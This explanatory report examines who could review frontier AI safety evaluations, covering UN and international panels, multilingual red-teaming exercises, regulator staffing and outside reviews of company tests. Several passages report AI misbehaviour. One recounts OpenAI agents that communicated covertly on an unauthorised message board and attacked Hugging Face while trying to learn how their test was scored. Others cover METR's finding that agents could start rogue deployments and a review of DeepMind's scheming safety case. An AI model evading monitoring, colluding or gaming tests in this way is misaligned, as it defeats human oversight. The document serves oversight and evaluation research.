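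The critics' other main complaint was about funding and conflicts of interest. The panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of interests. The critics asked for the funding details and the declarations, along with a standing committee on conflicts, recusal rules, records of meetings and a published method for reaching conclusions. The article discloses that Virginia Dignum herself served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel. The article's publisher has also received Omidyar money.

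The panel doesn't appear to have replied publicly. One of the critics' questions was whether governments could filter the text, as they do with the climate panel's summaries. The UN had already said in an FAQ, published before the report, that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Staff who helped edit the report answered to the panel on its content, but nine other people from UN agencies served as "rapporteurs", and the report doesn't explain what they did.

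On 1 July, a week before the criticism appeared, Bengio said that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" it (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026). That is a good reason to avoid recommendations, but it doesn't justify hiding scientific disagreements, which the procedures of the *International AI Safety Report* allow members to put on record.

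### What would have to change before either body could review an evaluation

The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise "existing research" in one annual report, with thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. The panel could publish a brief on how to test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks, but judging one company's test would fall outside its mandate unless the General Assembly changed the terms. The Assembly can do that in 2027, when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology.

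A panel with a new mandate would still need access to the evidence. Neither body can demand a company's test records, and the UN panel notes that government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) identified the same problem after a meeting of experts on AI and international relations. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a panel more rigorous but shuts out the companies' most recent information. A reviewing panel would need either a legal right to that information or a contract with each company, as well as secure ways to handle it.

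The UN panel's mandate is also limited to civilian matters. Its report treats the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as outside that mandate. If the panel reviewed a biological safety evaluation, it therefore could not consider whether a model helps a state's weapons programme.

Both bodies are also too large and slow for the work. Forty people who need three months to summarise published research couldn't review a model in the short time before its release. The UN panel can set up working groups, so it could keep three or four specialists ready for each type of risk. Those specialists would need to step aside from any review in which they had a conflict of interest, and their findings would have to go to someone who could delay a release or order a company to repeat a test.

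The *International AI Safety Report* would need more extensive changes before it could issue findings about individual companies. Its advisory panel includes serving officials, who might favor companies from their own countries, and its chair can overrule everyone. Giving the chair that power is tolerable for wording a literature summary, but a company facing an adverse finding would reasonably want more than one person to have made it.

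### What testers from several countries have found

Several exercises have brought together testers from different countries. These exercises provide better evidence than either panel of what regional diversity adds to evaluation, because the participants looked for faults in actual models.

In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Participants came from nine Asian countries, including China, India, Indonesia, Japan and Vietnam. Fifty-four people, many of them specialists in language or culture, worked together in Singapore, and more than 300 others took part online. They tried to make four language models produce stereotypes about people in their own countries, in English and in local languages.

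The local testers often succeeded, and more of their successful attempts were in local languages than in English. An English-speaking team might have missed many of these faults, because testers must recognize that a remark about a particular caste, province or accent is an insult before they can record it as a failure. The number of successes also depends on how often testers tried each language and how hard they pushed, so it isn't a failure rate. The challenge had no comparison team of outsiders working on the same models, so it is good evidence that local testers find cultural faults but weaker evidence of how many more they find than others would.

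The international network of government AI institutes has run more controlled tests. Its first joint exercise, in 2024, was mainly a trial run. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of one of Meta's Llama models. For the next exercise, Singapore's institute led a group that included Japan, Kenya, South Korea, France and the UK. The group translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models with publicly available weights. The prompts covered ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and five kinds of harm, among them violent crime, breaches of privacy and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

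Because everyone used versions of the same prompts, differences between languages are easier to interpret than in the red-teaming challenge. The group scored the answers partly with another AI model and partly with people. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the scoring both varied with the language and the type of harm. The variation in scoring matters more for a review body, because if an automated scorer misreads answers in Telugu, a company could report a good Telugu result in good faith, and a panel without a Telugu speaker would have no obvious reason to doubt it. The group also found that prompts had to fit the local culture, so literal translation wasn't enough.

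A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, again in several languages. Its main purpose was to learn how to run such tests, so it provides little evidence about which faults a mixed team finds.

The models in all these exercises are now old, and current ones may do better in many of the same languages. But the United Nations panel reports that models still produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also gives an example from Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

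### Legitimacy and finding faults

Regional diversity could make governments more willing to accept a panel's judgement, or it could help the panel find faults, and the evidence for these two benefits is different.

The argument that broad representation gives a panel legitimacy rests mostly on statements by governments and experts. Carnegie's experts thought that worldwide political support depends on including many groups, even though this somewhat reduces speed and clarity. In the General Assembly, Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, called for their fair inclusion in decisions about AI, and 117 countries approved a panel built on that principle. Their votes show support for the panel's membership, since it had not yet written anything. It is unknown whether those governments will trust an unwelcome finding more because one of their citizens helped write it.

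The UN panel's diversity also failed to win over the United States, whose agreement matters most for access to models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, according to the panel's report. Two Americans sit on the panel, but their government voted against it. Even if a hundred governments trusted a regionally balanced review body, it could still be unable to see the test records it needed.

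The case that local knowledge helps find faults is stronger but narrower. The exercises show that people who know a language and culture can find failures of safeguards, scoring and translation that an English-only test would miss. The UN panel suggests an example where this would matter for misuse, a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. A company that tested its model only on fake bank emails in English could easily overlook such a scam.

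Much less of this applies to the laboratory part of a biological evaluation. An experiment on cells would give the same result in Boston and Nairobi, and a virologist from either city should notice if a trial left out the hardest step. Local knowledge might still help with what equipment people can get and which suppliers check their customers. Language also matters for safeguards, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Swahili.

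The exercises all tested people who found faults by using models, whereas panel members review reports of tests run by others. Nationality is also a poor substitute for the relevant skills, because a Telugu speaker in London can check Telugu answers and a Kenyan virologist may never have thought about mobile-money fraud. To find out whether regional balance helps reviewers, someone could plant known errors in an evaluation report and give it to two panels with the same specialisms, one drawn from a single region and the other from five. The errors would have to cover test design and statistics as well as language, because language errors alone would favour the mixed panel.

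## Counts and surveys of where AI evaluation expertise sits

Review bodies that accept advisers with ties to AI companies usually do so because those companies employ so many of the people who understand frontier models. Available counts support this for the people who build the models, but are much less clear about the people who know how to test them.

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 92%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics. Universities produced one alone and five with companies. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff pick models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations. They keep adding models to the list. A few more wouldn't change the companies' dominance, but the additions may explain why the UN panel counted 59 models from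 American institutions for 2025 while the AI Index lists only 50.

A count of models reflects who has computers and money as much as who has knowledge. It also doesn't separate general skill from knowledge of a developer's private methods. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models, so a professor may know how to train a large model without knowing how OpenAI trained its latest one. A review body can fix a shortage of skill by hiring, but hiring doesn't solve the problem of secrecy.

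### Where new AI doctorates go

The figures for new doctorates are less lopsided. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75% of people who finished an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2024 went to industry and 31.59% stayed in academia. Less than 5% went into government, as in every year since 2010.

Industry's share of new doctorates peaked at 77% in 2022, according to *AI in Academia* (Boston, 2026). But Stanford HAI's chapter on education reports that the number of new doctorates rose 22% between 2022 and 2024 while the "share" going to industry stayed flat. The chapter probably means the number of people, not the share. If 77 of every 100 new graduates joined companies in 2022, and the total then grew to 122 while companies still took 77, their share would fall to 63%, almost exactly the figure for 2024. So companies seem to have hired about as many new graduates as before, while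 universities absorbed the growth.

This weakens the claim that companies are drawing AI talent away from universities, but it is limited evidence about safety evaluations, because most people with an AI doctorate have never tested a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The figures also leave out professors who move to companies in mid-career and everyone who trained in China, which produced 30 of the 95 notable models. Government's tiny share is probably the most worrying figure for a review body, which has to recruit from the same graduates.

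### How many people work for the regulators

The best-documented public team is A3, the EU AI Office's AI safety unit, which supervises the most capable models. Politico counted 37 officials there just before the unit gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to the Croatian news site tportal. Stan (2026) put the number at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

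The Commission gives a higher number. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The counts may differ because they were made at different times or because some include support staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would roughly double the unit, but 38 is so close to the unit's existing size that Fortune may have been describing existing staff.

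The office had about 145 staff in August, so roughly a quarter of them worked on frontier models. The rest include lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, according to the European Commission. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office, which then had a little over 125 people, planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year. It has since grown by about 20. Dagens PS says supervising the strongest models requires over 150 people, more than the office's entire staff, but doesn't explain where that figure comes from.

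Headcounts don't measure competence, and there is little public information about what the unit's staff can do. Its head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a career official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety. Its first staff member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, used to work for Google in Zürich. Five staff who had run a dangerous-capability test would probably matter more than another 30 who hadn't, but the Commission doesn't name its junior officials, so outsiders can't count how many have done so.

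Both tportal and Dagens PS blame the slow hiring largely on pay, since EU salary scales are rigid and companies can offer far more, though neither says how large the gap is. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy organisation, also wants the Commission to offer secure contracts, which suggests that money isn't the only obstacle. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Pay probably doesn't explain that vacancy, because the Commission eventually chose someone who already worked there.

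Recent headcounts are harder to find for the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it is difficult to say whether the EU's unit is small compared with its peers. It is certainly small compared with the companies it supervises, which employ thousands.

### Independent evaluators have more money than people

METR had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC (2026). Its funding has grown much faster. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay those commitments over several years, so the figures aren't quite comparable. But as recently as its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was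 asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work.

Other evaluators have grown too. Vals AI, a company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Epoch AI, which counts models and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Its largest grant from that funder the previous year was $8.5 million.

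Most of these figures come from the organisations themselves, which have reasons to present them favourably. Nonprofits use progress reports partly to seek donations, and startups want to appear to be growing. Even so, the best-known evaluators now seem less constrained by money than by a shortage of qualified people. Even with $71 million, METR can't quickly hire experienced staff if most of the candidates work for the companies it tests.

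Demand for those people is about to rise. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Audit firms, regulators and advisory panels will then be recruiting from the same small group. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors lacking some of the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. That would spread the existing specialists more widely without increasing their number.

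METR receives money from donors but still depends on AI companies for free computing and access to models. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the providers. METR declines donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the AI Office on how to assess loss of control, so the EU's regulator is getting advice from an organisation that relies on the goodwill of companies the regulator supervises. The AI Office could reduce this dependence by using its new powers to obtain access to a model and letting METR test it on the Office's behalf.

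### Which experts work where

OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that the infrastructure and expertise needed for some safety tests are "not commonly available outside of major AI labs". It gave this as the reason it asked outsiders to review, rather than repeat, its tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. In those tests, run before the model's release, OpenAI trained it further to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it in fields such as biology.

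OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because this keeps the experiments under its control. It is also combining two shortages, one of expertise and one of computers. A university team might know how to do this training but lack the computers, which a government could pay for. Still, the claim is plausible for the newest models, since few people outside the companies have worked with anything comparable.

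Other subjects have a different pattern:

| What a reviewer needs to understand | Who mostly has the knowledge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models and drawing out their abilities | AI companies | OpenAI asked outsiders to check its worst-case training, not to repeat it |
| Pathogens and laboratory work | Universities, government laboratories and specialist nonprofits | OpenAI invited outside experts to test its models on biology and used SecureBio's virology test |
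| Nuclear weapons | Government laboratories | Anthropic worked with the US agency that maintains the country's warheads |
| Breaking into computers | Security agencies, private security firms and AI companies | OpenAI used the security firm Irregular to assess GPT-5 |
| Loss of control | AI companies and a few nonprofits | The AI Office pays METR for help with its methods |

The case for looking for experts outside the AI companies is strongest for nuclear weapons, because secrecy laws keep much of the knowledge inside government, but it is also good for pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, tells evaluators to consult subject specialists at every stage of a test whenever a risk lies outside their own field. These companies have no obvious reason to understate their own expertise, so this advice is more convincing than OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss. OpenAI doesn't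 say where its biology experts worked, so the gpt-oss example shows only that the company needed people from outside.

Knowledge of cyber operations is spread across governments, private security firms and AI companies. Security agencies have unique knowledge of foreign attackers, private firms are paid to break into their clients' systems, and AI companies need skilled people to defend their own. The EU's safety unit has managed to hire mainly in this field, despite its pay. Experts without ties to the company under review should therefore be easier for a panel to find in cybersecurity than in loss of control.

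No older profession supplies experts on loss of control of AI, and many of the independent experts who study it started at AI companies. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI for three years before founding METR in 2022. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's policy research and its work on preparing for very capable AI, and now runs AVERI, an AI auditing institute that launched in January 2026.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, which gives a rough idea of how many people outside the companies think seriously about evaluating frontier AI. None lists a frontier AI developer as an employer. They come from universities, think tanks, evaluation groups and a few businesses. At least five (Brundage, Bengio, Stix, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi) also sit on the EU's scientific panel. There are enough outsiders to fill one panel, but a second panel with different members might be hard to fill. Many of the 48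 are specialists in policy or law, who couldn't replace an engineer.

Some of the knowledge that reviewers need doesn't exist yet. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. The Frontier Model Forum calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature". AI companies don't know how well a test result predicts a model's behaviour in the real world, so a panel couldn't learn this even by recruiting every evaluator at OpenAI.

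### How outsiders get company knowledge, and companies get outside knowledge

The most direct way to get inside knowledge of a company is to hire someone who has it, as the AI Office did with Möller. A former employee knows where the company keeps its records and which tests its staff take seriously. That knowledge goes out of date quickly. Wout Schellaert, who evaluated models for OpenAI as a contractor in 2023, joined the AI Office in early 2025 and has since left.

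Former employees may also have no choice about keeping their shares, because they usually can't sell them until some time has passed (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). They can also be biased against a company. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A review body that hires only people who left in protest may judge a company more harshly than the evidence supports.

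Secondment, in which an employer lends someone for a fixed period, avoids the need to match a company's salary. American nuclear operators lend staff to INPO's review teams. A borrowed expert has current knowledge, but she remains tied to her employer because she will return there and may hope for a promotion. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed the reverse for AI, placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. These officials would stay on the public payroll and could learn how a company works by watching it. They would face some of the same pressures as embedded assessors, since they would spend every day among the people they were checking.

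#### Paid subject-matter testers

Companies have to get the expertise they lack from outside. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of subject-matter experts to try the models on biological tasks. The experts used "helpful-only" versions, trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Each expert made up a scenario, worked through it from start to finish with the model, and filled in a survey. They rated how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves, and noted which steps it gave real help with. OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to release the models and included them in its system cards.

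This method can reveal useful help that a fixed list of questions would miss, because a biologist can follow up on a vague answer to see whether the model supplies the detail. But the experts have to imagine being novices. Someone who has grown cells for 20 years may not remember what beginners get wrong, and may overrate instructions that a beginner couldn't carry out. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues tests directly whether beginners can carry out the instructions, but it takes months. The two methods would work best together, with the experts' notes helping to choose the tasks for the trial.

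OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. The compensation never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but OpenAI still decides whom to invite next time.

The publication rules may limit assessors' independence more than their pay does. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and accuracy. In extracts from its contracts, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, and one extract allows researchers to publish results from the public version. But helpful-only versions aren't normally released to the public. A biologist who found something alarming in one might therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish it even after the launch, although an attacker who got round the public model's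 safeguards could find the same thing.

The biologists with the most experience of frontier models may be the ones who have signed such agreements, so before appointing one to an advisory panel, a review body should ask what she can no longer discuss. In one of the extracts, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years for most information but continues for trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets.

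#### Interviews, industry guidance and board seats

Interviews cost much less than hiring, but they reveal only what people are willing and allowed to say. McCaslin and colleagues used them to learn what practitioners thought of chemical and biological tests. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who have read about the dismissals may be more careful in interviews, especially if the company has to approve them first.

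The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on evaluations pools the knowledge of safety experts at its member companies, gathered through interviews and workshops. The Forum also took comments from outside researchers "where possible". Much of the advice is sensible, such as testing a model with several differently worded prompts. The danger is that a regulator with 37 staff will adopt the companies' standards because it has no time to write its own. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office already relies partly on companies' own definitions of what counts as safe. She proposes a public list of the choices behind a safety claim, including when a company decided to stop testing, so that outsiders can question those choices even if the company made them alone.

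Governments have also given company executives seats on advisory boards. In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Its members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. These executives were helping to advise the government on what to expect of companies like their own, although academics, civil rights leaders and public officials also had seats. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees, including this one.

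A panel reviewing a safety evaluation would learn more from the engineer who ran the tests than from a chief executive. A chief executive can promise that a company will cooperate, which may be useful on a board that deals with general policy.

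## Outside reviews of AI companies' own safety evaluations

Since 2025, small groups of outsiders have reviewed the safety work of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies. These groups did much of what an advisory panel would do, although they weren't advising a public body.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models, after asking outsiders to review its worst-case tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't withdraw such models or add safeguards to them later, so a mistake in the tests would have been hard to undo.

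OpenAI chose METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, as the reviewers. According to OpenAI, it spent several weeks sharing test records and details of the extra training it had given the models, and collecting recommendations. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, according to the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

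OpenAI adopted three-quarters of the urgent recommendations and a fifth of the rest, which suggests that it paid attention to the reviewers' priorities. It also changed the extra training in response. But these fractions give a clearer sentence the same weight as a new experiment, and the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down could matter more than several it accepted.

OpenAI published its reasons for the recommendations it didn't adopt. The OPCW's Director-General and the US health secretary don't have to give their science boards such a reply, so a public review body could copy OpenAI's practice. However, OpenAI's usual contracts let it approve what assessors publish, so a reviewer who found one of its reasons weak might not have been free to explain why publicly. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, although METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies.

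### The review of DeepMind's safety case on scheming

An AI system is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model wasn't capable of causing severe harm in this way. Six people from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact and City St George's, University of London, then reviewed the argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and they published the results as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

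DeepMind clarified its main claim before the outside reviewers began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents. They didn't need DeepMind's permission to start, but they had to guess at things an employee could have told them in minutes. METR had closer contact with Anthropic when it reviewed the company's risk reports.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down concerns, so that the first person to speak would not set the agenda. The team then used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety arguments. Two members took one branch of the argument each, listed every reason a step might fail, and criticised each other's lists. The team also identified ways Gemini could cause severe harm, to check whether DeepMind had missed any, and developed three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion. Formally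 weighing how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim made two reviewers think harder but gave them nothing they could use directly, and they recommend it only if there is time.

Many of the gaps were things that DeepMind had left vague:

- The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deploying Gemini or had written it only as research.
- DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from one incident.
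- The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- DeepMind hadn't explained what would make the safety case invalid, although AI developers are actively working to improve many of the abilities whose absence it relied on.

The reviewers also challenged a central premise of DeepMind's argument, that a misaligned AI would need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. They cited two accidents in which nobody needed to hide anything. In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

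The CrowdStrike outage is the better example because it caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents, whereas its safety case is about deliberate misbehaviour. But an AI system trying to do harm could presumably exploit the same gaps in oversight that let people cause it by accident.

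The review came out in April 2026, long after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it could only help with later safety cases. Working full-time, the same six people might have finished in about three weeks, which is still longer than outside evaluators often get before a release.

Their work also suggests whom to choose for such a review. Checking whether an argument's steps follow from one another takes experience of safety cases more than knowledge of AI, so a panel could use engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who are less likely to have ties to AI companies. The panel would still need someone who understands AI evaluations to judge whether the test tasks measure what DeepMind claimed, and such a person is harder to find without ties to AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths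 during their careers.

### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR, which relies on donors rather than company fees, wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning, along with unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI.

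METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. It expected agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more resistant within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor corrections and additions in response. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting details were removed without a note.

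A company could also leave the exercise without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If one did, the report may describe only the companies that were comfortable with METR's findings.

METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and weren't very relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. None of this is a strong reason to doubt the main conclusion, but a regulator would very much want the comparisons, since it has to decide which company to examine first. METR also wrote a private report for each company, so any changes a company made in response may never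 become public.

METR (2026) worked under stricter terms in the next assessment of an OpenAI model, its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It was under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. A panel that relies on METR's work would need to check the terms of each report, because METR does not always have final say over the content.

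### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI. METR didn't accept payment for the work, according to CNBC. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three at first had two days on site and later returned twice, for six days in total.

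According to findings published in August, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

Three people each reading one message a minute for eight hours a day would read fewer than 9,000 in six days. The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. This doesn't make the broad findings unreliable, but claims about what the agents didn't do need more caution, because a careless reader can easily miss a rare message. A panel that uses AI this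 way should check a random sample by hand and record which company's model did the reading.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood, seem to have told the public more about the HuggingFace hack than OpenAI did. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the two reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. He was far more impressed, and alarmed, by the investigators' account of how the agents had behaved.

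OpenAI's report included plans to improve its training, supervision and response to incidents. OpenAI might have made the same changes without outside investigators, so it is hard to credit the review for them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems of the earlier reviews because they could follow a model through training, instead of seeing it days before release, and ask an engineer what a document means.

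Anthropic was the first to act, announcing within days that staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justified this by the importance and urgency of the work, but it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools, so a harsh assessment could put two of its sources of income at risk. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't address this conflict.

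Anthropic was also talking to METR and other nonprofits that planned to try parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. That would remove the fee, but they would still depend on Anthropic for access.

OpenAI set out its expectations for safety assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported four areas and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security weakness that an attacker could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a test was badly designed, since publishing that wouldn't help an attacker much.

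Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, argues that the more basic problem is that companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, which makes talk of "auditing" premature. The review of DeepMind's safety case supports this, since DeepMind had made an unusually clear claim and the reviewers still had to define its most important term. But outsiders can be useful without a formal claim to check, as in the Hugging Face investigation, where they mostly had to find out what had happened.

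### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had not yet announced any embedded assessors when it fired three safety employees in October. It told CNBC that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* on Boise State Public Radio. Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. He feared this would let the company cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed his description and said it was committed to embedding assessors and was finalising their contracts.

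The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Both sides could be describing the same messages, because an employee who tells an evaluator something useful may well be passing on sensitive information.

The case exposes a gap that a review body could fill. An employee assigned to help an assessor needs to know in advance which facts she may share and who decides if she is unsure. Otherwise, her safest course is to share as little as possible. A written list of permitted subjects would help, as would a promise from the company not to punish honest mistakes in answering an assessor's questions.

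### OpenAI's November programme

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies interpretability, or what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Time and terms |
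|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring of models | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no fee |
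| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results.)

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the task, assessors may get access including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. This is far more than outside testers have usually had. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

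Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than a review, because its main readers are the people whose models it studies. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it to contract work and mentioned a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused. A public panel could still use Goodfire's findings, but shouldn't count them as independent confirmation of OpenAI's claims.

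#### Access to models and staff

Apollo has the most specific task. OpenAI has given it four claims to assess, including that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' control. This partly answers Cotra's objection. Apollo will see relevant code, data and training results, and can put its own questions to versions of models saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

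Apollo can suggest OpenAI employees to speak with, but it may have substantive conversations only with those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. That rule could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from, such as an engineer who thinks her manager ignored a warning.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will work with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and will read transcripts from earlier training and tests. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so that readers can judge how much the refusals limited the assessment.

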